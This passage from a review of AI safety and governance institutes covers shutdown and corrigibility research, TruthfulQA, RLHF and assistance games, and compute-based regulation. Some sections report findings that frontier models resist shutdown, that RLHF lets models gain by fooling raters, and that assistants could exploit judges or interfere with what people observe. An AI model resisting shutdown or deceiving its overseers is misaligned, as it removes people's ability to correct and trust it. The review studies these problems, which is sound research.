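FHI took a different approach to the off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to stop a machine from resisting shutdown. CHAI's method makes the machine uncertain about its goal. Another adjusts its rewards so that it is indifferent between shutting down and continuing, and a third makes it behave as if shutdown will never happen. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, wrote a paper on indifference in 2010. He also co-wrote *Corrigibility* (2015) with MIRI researchers. That paper helped establish the word as the usual term for a machine's tendency to accept correction.

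In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind asked whether repeatedly interrupting a machine would teach it the wrong behaviour. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains a worker has to switch the robot off and carry it back in. The robot might learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors even on dry days, while a cleverer robot might learn to avoid the worker.

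Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), estimates what an action would be worth if the robot always took the best available action afterwards. A forced stop does not change that estimate, so the robot can learn the same behaviour as if nobody had interrupted it. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the robot actually took next, even if it was forced, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof holds only if interruptions are infrequent enough to leave the robot the uninterrupted experience it needs to learn.

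Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the FHI work as complementary to theirs. It is about what a machine learns from being stopped, while CHAI's is about whether a machine that already plans well would let people stop it. Neither result applies directly to today's language models. Companies have commonly trained these models with methods that are closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning, in that they learn from the model's own recent behaviour.

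Sandberg lists several other alignment projects at FHI, including work on ways to isolate an AI system and to keep people involved while it learns. In one project, a person watched a program learn to play video games and blocked its disastrous moves until a second program had learned to do the blocking. FHI's technical work was varied and, unlike CHAI's, did not centre on a single theory.

Researchers now study the shutdown problem experimentally. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues showed that some frontier language models resist shutdown when they have unfinished tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites their work, presents a way to turn any record of an AI agent's actions into a shutdown test. Theorists are also still building on the earlier papers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the results of *Corrigibility* and of Orseau and Armstrong's paper to a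 wide class of machines that simply maximise expected reward. At GPI, Elliott Thornley tried to design agents with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. The institutes identified a real problem years before anyone could observe it in a working product, but none of their solutions has become standard.

### Tests of truthfulness and ability

FHI's most widely used technical work was *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test for language models. Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of Oxford and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wrote its 817 questions, which cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. They chose questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, a model trained to imitate internet text may repeat the myth that they get arthritis.

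The best model tested in TruthfulQA answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, although they usually do better on other tests. TruthfulQA attributed this to larger models being better at imitating people, including their mistakes. It concluded that training models to do something other than imitate was a more promising remedy than scale alone.

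Companies adopted the test quickly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 used it to show that training on human feedback had made the model more truthful, and Meta reported Llama 2's scores on it. However, the test is a measuring tool, not a method of alignment, and one of its three authors worked at a company that used it.

A high score on the original version of the test is now weak evidence that a model is truthful. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could score about 80% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the wrong answers had recognisable patterns. Evans and his colleagues released a corrected version with two options per question, but newer tests have largely replaced TruthfulQA for comparing leading models.

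CFI's researchers wanted to know what they could infer about a machine's underlying abilities from its test scores. Their Animal-AI project, led by Matthew Crosby, used methods from research on animal minds. A simulated animal searches an arena for food, and some tests check whether it understands that food still exists after rolling out of sight. The 2019 competition used 900 tests in ten categories. Entrants could practise in the arena but did not see the tests in advance, so they could not train on them.

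Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the AI entries. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation and were both poor at using tools, but the children were much better at tasks that involved taking detours or remembering hidden objects. The AI entries were reinforcement learning programs from 2019, so the results don't show what current models can do. The design is still useful because it separates abilities that a single overall score would combine.

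José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at Valencia and CFI, applied the same principle to language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), he and a large team, including Lexin Zhou and colleagues at Cambridge and Microsoft, defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning, specialised knowledge or attention. A language model rates each question on every scale. An AI system's ability score is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time.

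Researchers rated questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. The resulting profiles predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a new question correctly. The researchers also found that some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. For instance, one test of logical reasoning also required a good deal of specialised knowledge.

This work counts as alignment research only in a broad sense, because it doesn't make a machine pursue the right goals. It can still help safety researchers interpret their results. When a model doesn't carry out a harmful task, an ability profile helps show whether it was capable of doing so. Models are also less likely to reach the top of these scales than of an ordinary test, since researchers can add harder questions without changing what a score means.

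### What companies use instead

The main methods for training AI assistants came from outside these institutes. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to turn a language model into an assistant that follows instructions. In the same year, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles and supplies much of the feedback itself. Direct preference optimisation, a popular simplification of RLHF, came from Stanford in 2023, so universities could still contribute methods that companies wanted.

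RLHF shares CHAI's starting point that designers should learn what people want instead of writing it down. However, RLHF rewards a model for earning raters' approval, so the model can gain by fooling them. In an assistance game, the machine is rewarded for satisfying a human goal that it cannot observe, and deceiving the human does nothing to achieve that goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF discourages models from asking questions, because raters judge one response at a time.

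Laidlaw and colleagues say the apparently better idea has been used so little because planning while unsure of the goal takes an enormous amount of computation, and because the machine needs a realistic model of how people will respond to it. RLHF needs only ratings of finished answers, which are much easier to collect.

Their experiment was the first to make the approach work on a large problem. An assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier studies had used about ten possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's early attempts to help were mostly wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, instead uses part of a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions. A separate search procedure, adapted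 from DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to choose what to build.

Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the number of actions the person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and barely reduced the person's actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one misplaced block, it would often remove the others.

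The experiment shows that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems, but not that they beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with the imitation stage that normally precedes RLHF. They thought full RLHF would be hard to apply in Minecraft, where raters would have to judge single steps to the left or right. The theoretical case against deception also may not hold when people cannot observe everything themselves. Garber and colleagues cite work showing that a machine in an assistance game can then have reason to interfere with what people see.

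Progress on the theory continues at Berkeley. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient methods with a guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the two players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of plans would have earned. The paper also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The guarantee requires both the human and the machine to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real users are unlikely to do.

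For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues offered only a plan. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would know the real task. Programming might be a good place to start, since hidden tests can check the code. On most other tasks, the assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

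## What did their governance research say, and who acted on it?

Companies mostly did not use the institutes' alignment theory, but European and Californian laws closely resemble several of their proposals for governing AI. It is harder to show that the research led to these laws, because lawyers, companies and campaigners often proposed the same measures and governments seldom record where they got an idea. Most claims of influence therefore reach only the first or second step of the scale, meaning that officials cited the work or adopted something like it, but might have made the same decisions without it.

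### An agenda for a new field

Dafoe's agenda for GovAI, *AI Governance* (2018), consisted of questions, so no government could have enacted it. He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects a breakthrough and believes a big push would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. He wanted researchers to work out in advance what the lab, its rivals and governments should do.

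Dafoe divided AI governance research into three parts. Work on the technical landscape would cover what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. Work on AI politics would cover how companies, states and the public are likely to behave, including whether they will race each other. Work on ideal governance would cover what institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. Dafoe named four possible catastrophes: totalitarian rule made permanent by surveillance, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and a gradual loss of values as competition forces everyone to give up what they care about for power. He did not claim that any of these was likely. He focused on them partly because the scholars and donors he was writing for prioritised extreme risks.

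Other researchers took up the agenda. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites it when explaining what AI governance is. Sandberg wrote that with the agenda's publication and the launch of Dafoe's programme, the field had "a name, a plan, and a home". The agenda also recorded a discussion that was already under way. Dafoe's acknowledgements include Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who both worked on safety at AI companies, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. They would probably have kept discussing the subject without the agenda, but newcomers would have found it harder to join them.

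### Making developers' promises checkable

By 2019 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and 57 co-authors proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements that evidence can count for or against. For example, a statement that outside experts spent two weeks trying to extract dangerous instructions from a model, with a list of what they obtained, is much easier to check than a vague promise to build AI responsibly. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, standards and institutions and pay little attention to what manufacturers say about safety.

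Four of their ten recommendations concerned institutions. Developers should run red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to misuse a system or make it fail. They should also pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws, and share information about accidents. A task force should work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The software recommendations covered records that let investigators trace an accident, research on interpreting what happens inside a model, and tools that protect people's data. The hardware recommendations were to develop more secure chips, have at least one lab measure precisely how much computing power a project used, and spend public money on computing power for academics. Without that funding, academics could not test companies' claims about their largest systems.

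Much of this is now normal practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the results of red-team exercises when they release major models, and the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable ones. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who found a single prompt that defeated all its safeguards against biological misuse. California has required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state since January 2026.

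That is good evidence that the practices were adopted, but weak evidence that the report caused it. Security firms had used red teams and bounties for years, and airlines had long reported accidents and near misses. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, so when it adopted these practices, it was partly following its own staff. Another two were at Cambridge, where they belonged to both CSER and CFI. Still, the Cambridge researchers had helped to write a detailed list of safeguards two and a half years before ChatGPT, and most of it has held up well.

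### Computing power as a point of control

Sastry and colleagues, from GovAI, CFI, CSER, OpenAI and elsewhere, argued for governing AI through computing power, or compute, because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model at almost no cost. They gave four reasons why compute is unusually easy to control. Large projects need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and people can count chips and measure how much work they do. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones.

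A large training project is conspicuous because it needs so many chips. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations, on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second but do useful work only 40% of the time. The job would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years. To finish in three months, the developer would need about 32,000 chips.

According to Sastry and colleagues, governments could use computing power to govern AI in three ways. They could see who is building what, for instance by keeping an international register of chips or requiring cloud companies to report very large customers. They could influence who gets compute, subsidising useful research or slowing overall progress. They could also enforce rules through the hardware itself. In one version, several parties would all have to approve a risky training job before a group of chips could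 run it.

The authors disagreed about which of these measures were desirable, and some depend on technology that does not exist yet. They warned that careless controls could expose private data and trade secrets, or put too much power in a few hands. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to review the controls regularly.

Lawmakers have mostly adopted the simplest idea, a threshold. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

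C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so this model would face the Act's strictest rules for such models. It would fall below California's threshold of 10^26.

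The 2024 paper cannot have caused these thresholds. President Biden's executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on their own figure that December. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislature also used 10^26 later that year. The United States had also restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that governments were already using compute in these ways, and credited Tim Hwang with an early account, from 2018, of its importance.

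An earlier paper from the same network is more likely to have influenced the order and the Act. In July 2023, before either decision, GovAI's researchers and their co-authors suggested "some very large amount of computational resources" as a first test of which models to regulate. Policymakers could plausibly have adopted this idea, but the published texts of the order and the Act do not show where the numbers came from. The more original proposals have made less progress. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, a modest form of hardware control.

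Thresholds also become less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same abilities from less compute. Some specialised systems, such as models that design molecules, can be dangerous at well below 10^25 operations. Sastry and colleagues listed both problems.

### Rules for the most capable models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested the compute test and is the closest this network came to drafting a law. Its 24 authors included staff of GovAI, CSER, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among them Horvitz, who had started AI100. The authors defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.

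"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argued that ordinary product rules would not work for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and a developer may not notice them before release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Models also spread quickly. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 trying to turn it into something like ChatGPT.

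Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation needed standards for developers, ways for regulators to see developers' work, and ways to enforce the standards. They said developers should at least assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep watching for new risks. A regulator could enforce this with fines or, if the danger became great enough, by requiring a licence. They also considered licences for development, because a licence for release might not stop thieves from stealing a model beforehand or a company from using it internally.

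Two laws now in force contain most of these elements, as the table shows. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53.

| Proposal in Anderljung and colleagues | EU AI Act and its 2025 code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Select models by training compute | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26; the main duties apply to developers with revenue over $500 million |
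| Risk assessment that guides release | Required | Developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Reports to regulators | Developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Developer sends the state summaries of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models |
| Reports of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
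| Outside experts | Code expects independent evaluation, with exceptions | Developer must disclose how far it used them |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Through the EU's general whistleblower law | Specific protection for staff who work on serious risks |
| Licence | None | None |

Developers adopted some of the standards before any law required them. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to the results of dangerous-capability tests, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. SB 53 then required such frameworks from the largest developers. But Anthropic had developed its approach with the evaluation group now called METR, so GovAI shares the credit with people outside these institutes.

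*From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends the 2023 paper as an overview of possible requirements, alongside references to the EU Act, Biden's order and British guidance on frontier safety. This shows that other researchers noticed the paper, but not that the officials who wrote those documents used it.

The paper was also open to suspicion because several of its authors worked for leading AI companies, which could afford the proposed rules more easily than newcomers could. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Anderljung and colleagues thanked for feedback, published an essay the same month arguing that such controls would concentrate power in a few firms. Anderljung and colleagues warned against overregulation and wrote that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. European and Californian legislators adopted the reporting duties but not the licensing requirement, which had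 worried critics most.

### AI Now and impact assessments

AI Now, which was outside the network, started from harms that had already happened. In April 2018 Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies that use software to help decide, for example, who gets benefits or whom the police watch. Before buying a system, the agency would publish a description of it and examine its likely effects on fairness and rights. Outside researchers could study the system, the public would have time to comment, and anyone the system harmed could challenge it.

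A year later, Canada made assessments of the same name compulsory for much of its federal government. Officials answer a questionnaire that gives each system an impact level from I to IV. Systems at higher levels need more review and human involvement, and departments must publish the assessment results. In the United States, instructions that the Trump administration issued in April 2025 require federal agencies to complete impact assessments for high-impact uses of AI. The EU AI Act places a similar duty on public bodies that use high-risk systems.

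These governments kept the impact assessment but weakened the parts that gave outsiders power. In Canada, the department fills in its own questionnaire, and the public has no guaranteed period for comment before the system is put into use. AI Now's direct influence is uncertain, because Canadian departments already had to assess effects on privacy, and environmental agencies had used impact assessments for decades. But the idea applied to software that agencies were already buying, and governments put it into practice within a year. The proposals for frontier models took longer to become law, although they came from a larger and better-funded network.

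### Evidence to Parliament

Britain is the best place to check an institute's claims, because its government published documents at each stage. In 2016, FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford policy group, made a joint submission to an inquiry by MPs into robotics and AI (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI also answered questions in person. The Oxford Martin School (2016) publicised its researchers' contribution when the inquiry's report came out in October.

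The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* cites FHI and CSER as examples of British intellectual leadership and describes their proposal for a commission like Mary Warnock's on fertility treatment in the 1980s. The MPs then recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Their recommendation looks more like an idea from the innovation foundation Nesta, which had proposed a body modelled on the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, because that commission was permanent and Warnock's was temporary.

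The government did not set up that commission. In its November 2017 budget, it announced money for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which would advise ministers on data and AI but not regulate anyone. Cambridge claims credit for the CDEI on CFI's behalf.

The University of Cambridge gave CFI more credit in its shorter descriptions than in its full account. In the body of its REF case study, the university wrote that CFI was "partly responsible" for including AI governance in CDEI's remit and conceded that many other organisations had lobbied for such a body. In the case study's summary and on its public web page, it attributed the inclusion to CFI's research without qualification and did not mention the other organisations.

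The first piece of evidence does not match the claim. Cambridge wrote that the MPs had agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body, but the paragraph it cited from their report, paragraph 65, does not mention Price. It quotes Cotton-Barratt and describes the joint submission and Nesta's proposal. Price did send the committee evidence, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, but he did so in a personal capacity and described CFI as a new centre still "to be based in Cambridge". He also co-founded CSER, so Cambridge deserves part of the credit for the joint submission. The evidence supports a claim for CSER and its partners much better than one for CFI.

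The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), a consultation paper published in June, traced CDEI to a promise in the 2017 Conservative manifesto and to calls for a new body from the British Academy and Royal Society, the Royal Statistical Society and an earlier report by the same committee of MPs. The two academies were already involved in January 2017, when the leaders of their joint project welcomed the promise ministers made in their reply to the MPs to draw on outside expertise (British Academy, 2017).

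An annex to the UK government's paper lists 14 reports and initiatives that had helped to shape the plans. The list includes the MPs' report on robotics and AI, so the joint submission may have had an indirect effect. CFI is not on the list. The paper also does not name CFI among the research centres that CDEI would work with, although it names the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had only just been announced.

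CFI replied to the consultation, and the UK government's response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (November 2018), lists it among the respondents. Ministers received more than 100 replies and made only "limited changes" to their plans.

Cambridge's best evidence concerns earlier events inside the department. Cora Govett, a senior official, wrote that Stephen Cave of CFI had given her team critical help in establishing the need for a new body, and had "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. She mentioned a discussion paper on targeting, the use of data to decide what each person sees online. The published record fits this part of her account. Targeting was the first of six areas of work in the June consultation, and in the autumn the government asked CDEI to begin with studies of how data shapes people's experiences online and of bias in algorithms.

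CFI can therefore fairly claim that officials adopted some of its advice on what CDEI should study, but the documents do not show that CDEI would have had no role in AI governance without CFI. CDEI also proved less important than its founders had hoped. Ministers promised to give it a legal basis but never did, and in 2024 they renamed it and kept it as a unit inside a government department.

Cambridge's other claims vary just as much in quality. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, paid CFI to study what Nuffield's new Ada Lovelace Institute should work on, and Nuffield's chief executive wrote that the institute's strategy reflected the study's conclusions. This is good evidence of adoption, since Nuffield commissioned the study for that purpose. The evidence of influence on the Vatican is that researchers from a Church working group cited CFI's work in two footnotes.

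Cambridge also claims influence on OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which warns against a race to build advanced AI. CFI had hosted a workshop with OpenAI two months earlier, but the only OpenAI source listed in the case study is the charter itself. FHI had published a mathematical model of such a race in 2013, so OpenAI could easily have found the idea elsewhere. The case study's summary also mentions contributions to American and European strategies, but the detailed account gives no example of either.

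### *Future Proof* and the people who joined the government

*Future Proof*, published in June 2021, was more practical. Toby Ord of FHI wrote it with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. They asked the government to monitor AI progress, recruit more technical experts, keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and appoint a chief risk officer.

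The government took some of these steps. In September 2021 the National AI Strategy stated that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons whatever role AI came to play. Later that year, ministers created a head of resilience, a narrower post than the chief risk officer that *Future Proof* had proposed. These matches meet the second step of the scale if officials had read the report, which is likely because its authors were in regular contact with Whitehall. No published draft shows that the report changed the wording of any policy.

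The need for technical experts became urgent in 2023, when the government created a taskforce on frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* while at FHI and *Frontier AI Regulation* while at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser.

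Others moved between the same institutions. Jess Whittlestone worked on CFI's study for Nuffield and later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Markus Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates British policy.

The Oxford group may have had its strongest influence through former staff, who can carry an institute's ideas into decisions without citing it, but this influence is difficult to measure. Leung came to the government from OpenAI, and her experience there may have mattered more to the people who hired her than her time at Oxford. The British institute also recruited senior researchers from elsewhere, such as Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute would have existed without FHI's alumni, though it might have started more slowly and known less about earlier proposals.

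### FLI's principles, letters and lobbying

FLI has attracted more public attention than any of the research centres. Its conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017 produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Those who endorsed the list included Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who all went on to lead companies that compete to build the most capable models. California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles in 2018, but it had no legal force.

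In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures and worldwide news coverage, but no leading company paused. Musk signed it and founded an AI company, xAI, the same month. In April a group of members of the European Parliament negotiating the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, and called for an international summit on AI. Britain hosted one in November. The lawmakers' response shows that the letter achieved more than publicity, but ministers had other reasons to hold a summit after the success of ChatGPT.

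In October 2025, FLI went further and published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Neither the United States nor the EU has enacted such a ban, and the leading companies continue to build more capable models. The statement might still affect policy by showing politicians that the idea has support on both the left and the right.

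There is better evidence that FLI's less publicised work on the EU AI Act had an effect. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use. A system for screening job applicants would have faced strict rules, but a general model that could be adapted for that purpose mostly would not. FLI argued that this put the burden on the wrong company. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot retrain the model or find out much about how the developer made it.

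In May 2022 the French government, which then chaired the negotiations between member states, drafted duties for developers of general-purpose AI. The member states approved a version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had negotiated the text before the release, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with self-regulation. FLI was among the groups that campaigned against this proposal, and the final law kept the binding rules.

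FLI was one of many organisations involved. In April 2023, leaders of AI Now helped write a brief, supported by more than 50 experts, that also opposed an exemption for general-purpose systems. Parliament's negotiators had their own reasons to include these systems, and their wide use was obvious by then. The dates are enough to claim that lawmakers adopted FLI's position, and to reasonably suspect that European rules would have been weaker without such lobbying, but not to show that FLI's part was decisive.

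### Would governments have acted anyway?

Most of the policies described above came after ChatGPT. Within a year of its release, Biden had signed his executive order, Britain had held its summit and opened its institute, and EU negotiators were close to a final deal. A sceptic can reasonably argue that officials needed only to see the product to act, and that they could have borrowed rules from other dangerous industries, as Anderljung and colleagues did when they took licensing from aviation, medicine, power generation and banking. Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, two months before their paper appeared. Anderljung and colleagues also cite a poll from January 2022 in which 52% of Americans already supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems before release.

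The best argument that this research had influence is that governments had to act quickly and had little expertise of their own. Researchers had already worked out how to test models for dangerous abilities, what developers should report, and why compute is a convenient way to decide which developers the rules cover, and some of them were available to hire. EU member states had drafted duties for general-purpose AI before the public took much interest, which shows that arguments made before ChatGPT could affect a law.

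China also regulated generative AI in 2023, which allows a rough comparison. Its rules focus on prohibited content, algorithm registration and data security, and set no compute threshold like those in Europe and California. This suggests that a government will respond to such a technology with or without these institutes, and that its response depends partly on which experts it consults. The evidence is weak, because China's political system would probably have produced different rules anyway.

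Having an idea ready was not enough to get it adopted if it would cost companies a great deal. Sandberg describes FHI's windfall clause as influential, but no leading developer has publicly signed one. A company that did would promise to share its AI profits widely if they ever reached an enormous size, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Licensing and a pause have also failed to become law in Europe or California, whereas testing and reporting requirements, which let companies carry on much as before, have passed.

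ChatGPT therefore better explains why governments acted in 2023, though the institutes' research helps to explain what those governments chose to do. The evidence for the institutes' influence is strongest on details, such as which models a law covers and what developers have to report. Even for these details, proof would require early drafts of the laws or accounts from officials with no ties to the institutes, and governments have published very little of either.

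## What did the humanities add?

Governments mostly adopted tests, thresholds and reporting duties from these institutes. CFI also employed philosophers, historians and literary scholars, who worked on other questions, such as where people get their ideas about AI and what to do when two values conflict. CFI is the best case for judging what such scholars add, because its founders planned to include them from the start and had ten years of funding for them.

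### Stories about intelligent machines

In 2017 and 2018 CFI and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, studied the stories people tell about AI, including those in films, novels, news coverage and scientists' own claims. More than 150 people attended their four workshops, including AI researchers, anthropologists, journalists and politicians. One workshop looked at the history of such stories, and another at what scientists had learned from public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change.

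The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces stories about intelligent machines back to the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden servants who can think and speak. Modern stories in English usually give AI a human body and end in paradise or disaster, and they come from a narrow range of authors. An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control is a frequent theme in films about AI. These patterns arise partly because studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier hits, and partly because little happens in a perfect world.

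The workshops based their case that stories matter on earlier technologies. In 1954 the head of America's atomic energy agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and decades later people still cited that promise as an example of hype. Some participants also thought that fear had helped to make nuclear engineers careful. For AI, the report warned that false hopes could end in a burst bubble, and that false fears could lead to bad regulation or draw attention away from biased software.

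These effects are plausible, but nobody at the workshops measured them. The Royal Society acknowledged this by describing the report as an account of discussions, not a systematic review. The Society also thought human-like AI might be centuries away, if possible at all, so it may have dismissed some fears that now look reasonable.

CFI also collected quantitative data in a separate survey with the BBC. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear that the hope might go wrong.

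| Story about AI | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: it makes daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Fear: it replaces people at work and in relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Hope: it lets people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Fear: it makes people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Hope: it becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
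| Fear: people come to prefer it to other people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Hope: it strengthens the armed forces | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Fear: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Two of the four supposed hopes for AI worried more people than they excited. About 62% of respondents, including one who wrote "Who is going to ask me?", disagreed that they could influence how AI develops.

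The survey shows which stories people know and how they feel about them, but not that the stories caused the feelings. Only 14 respondents mentioned a work of fiction when they described AI, which Cave and colleagues thought too few to support a conclusion. Someone may fear for their job because they watched a machine replace a colleague, not because of a story. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to show different stories to different groups and compare their answers. Cave and colleagues also classed the perfect friend as an extreme idea, but companion chatbots have since made it much less far-fetched.

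### White robots and friendly robots

Stephen Cave, a philosopher who was CFI's executive director, and Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar, went on to ask why imaginary machines so often look white. *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) drew examples from humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock photographs, film and television, and considered three explanations. The first is that the people who make these images are mostly white. The second is that Western culture has long associated intelligence, professionalism and power with white people, so a designer who wants a machine to seem clever makes it look white. The third, and most contentious, is that people of colour can be left out of an imagined paradise altogether if white-looking machines do all the work. VentureBeat's *Researchers say the whiteness of AI in pop culture* (2020) quoted this third explanation at length.

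Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that AI is in essence the automation of mathematics and logic, which have no race. This is fair about algorithms, but Cave and Dihal's paper was about how people picture AI. Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021) made the more useful criticism that Cave and Dihal had neglected gender and the many ways in which whiteness appears. In the film *Ex Machina*, for example, the best-known robot looks like a white woman, but its inventor has also built robots that look Asian and Black.

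Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, since white-looking machines get all sorts of roles while other machines get a few stereotyped ones. *Ex Machina* fits this argument fairly well, because its Asian-looking robot is a servant who never speaks.

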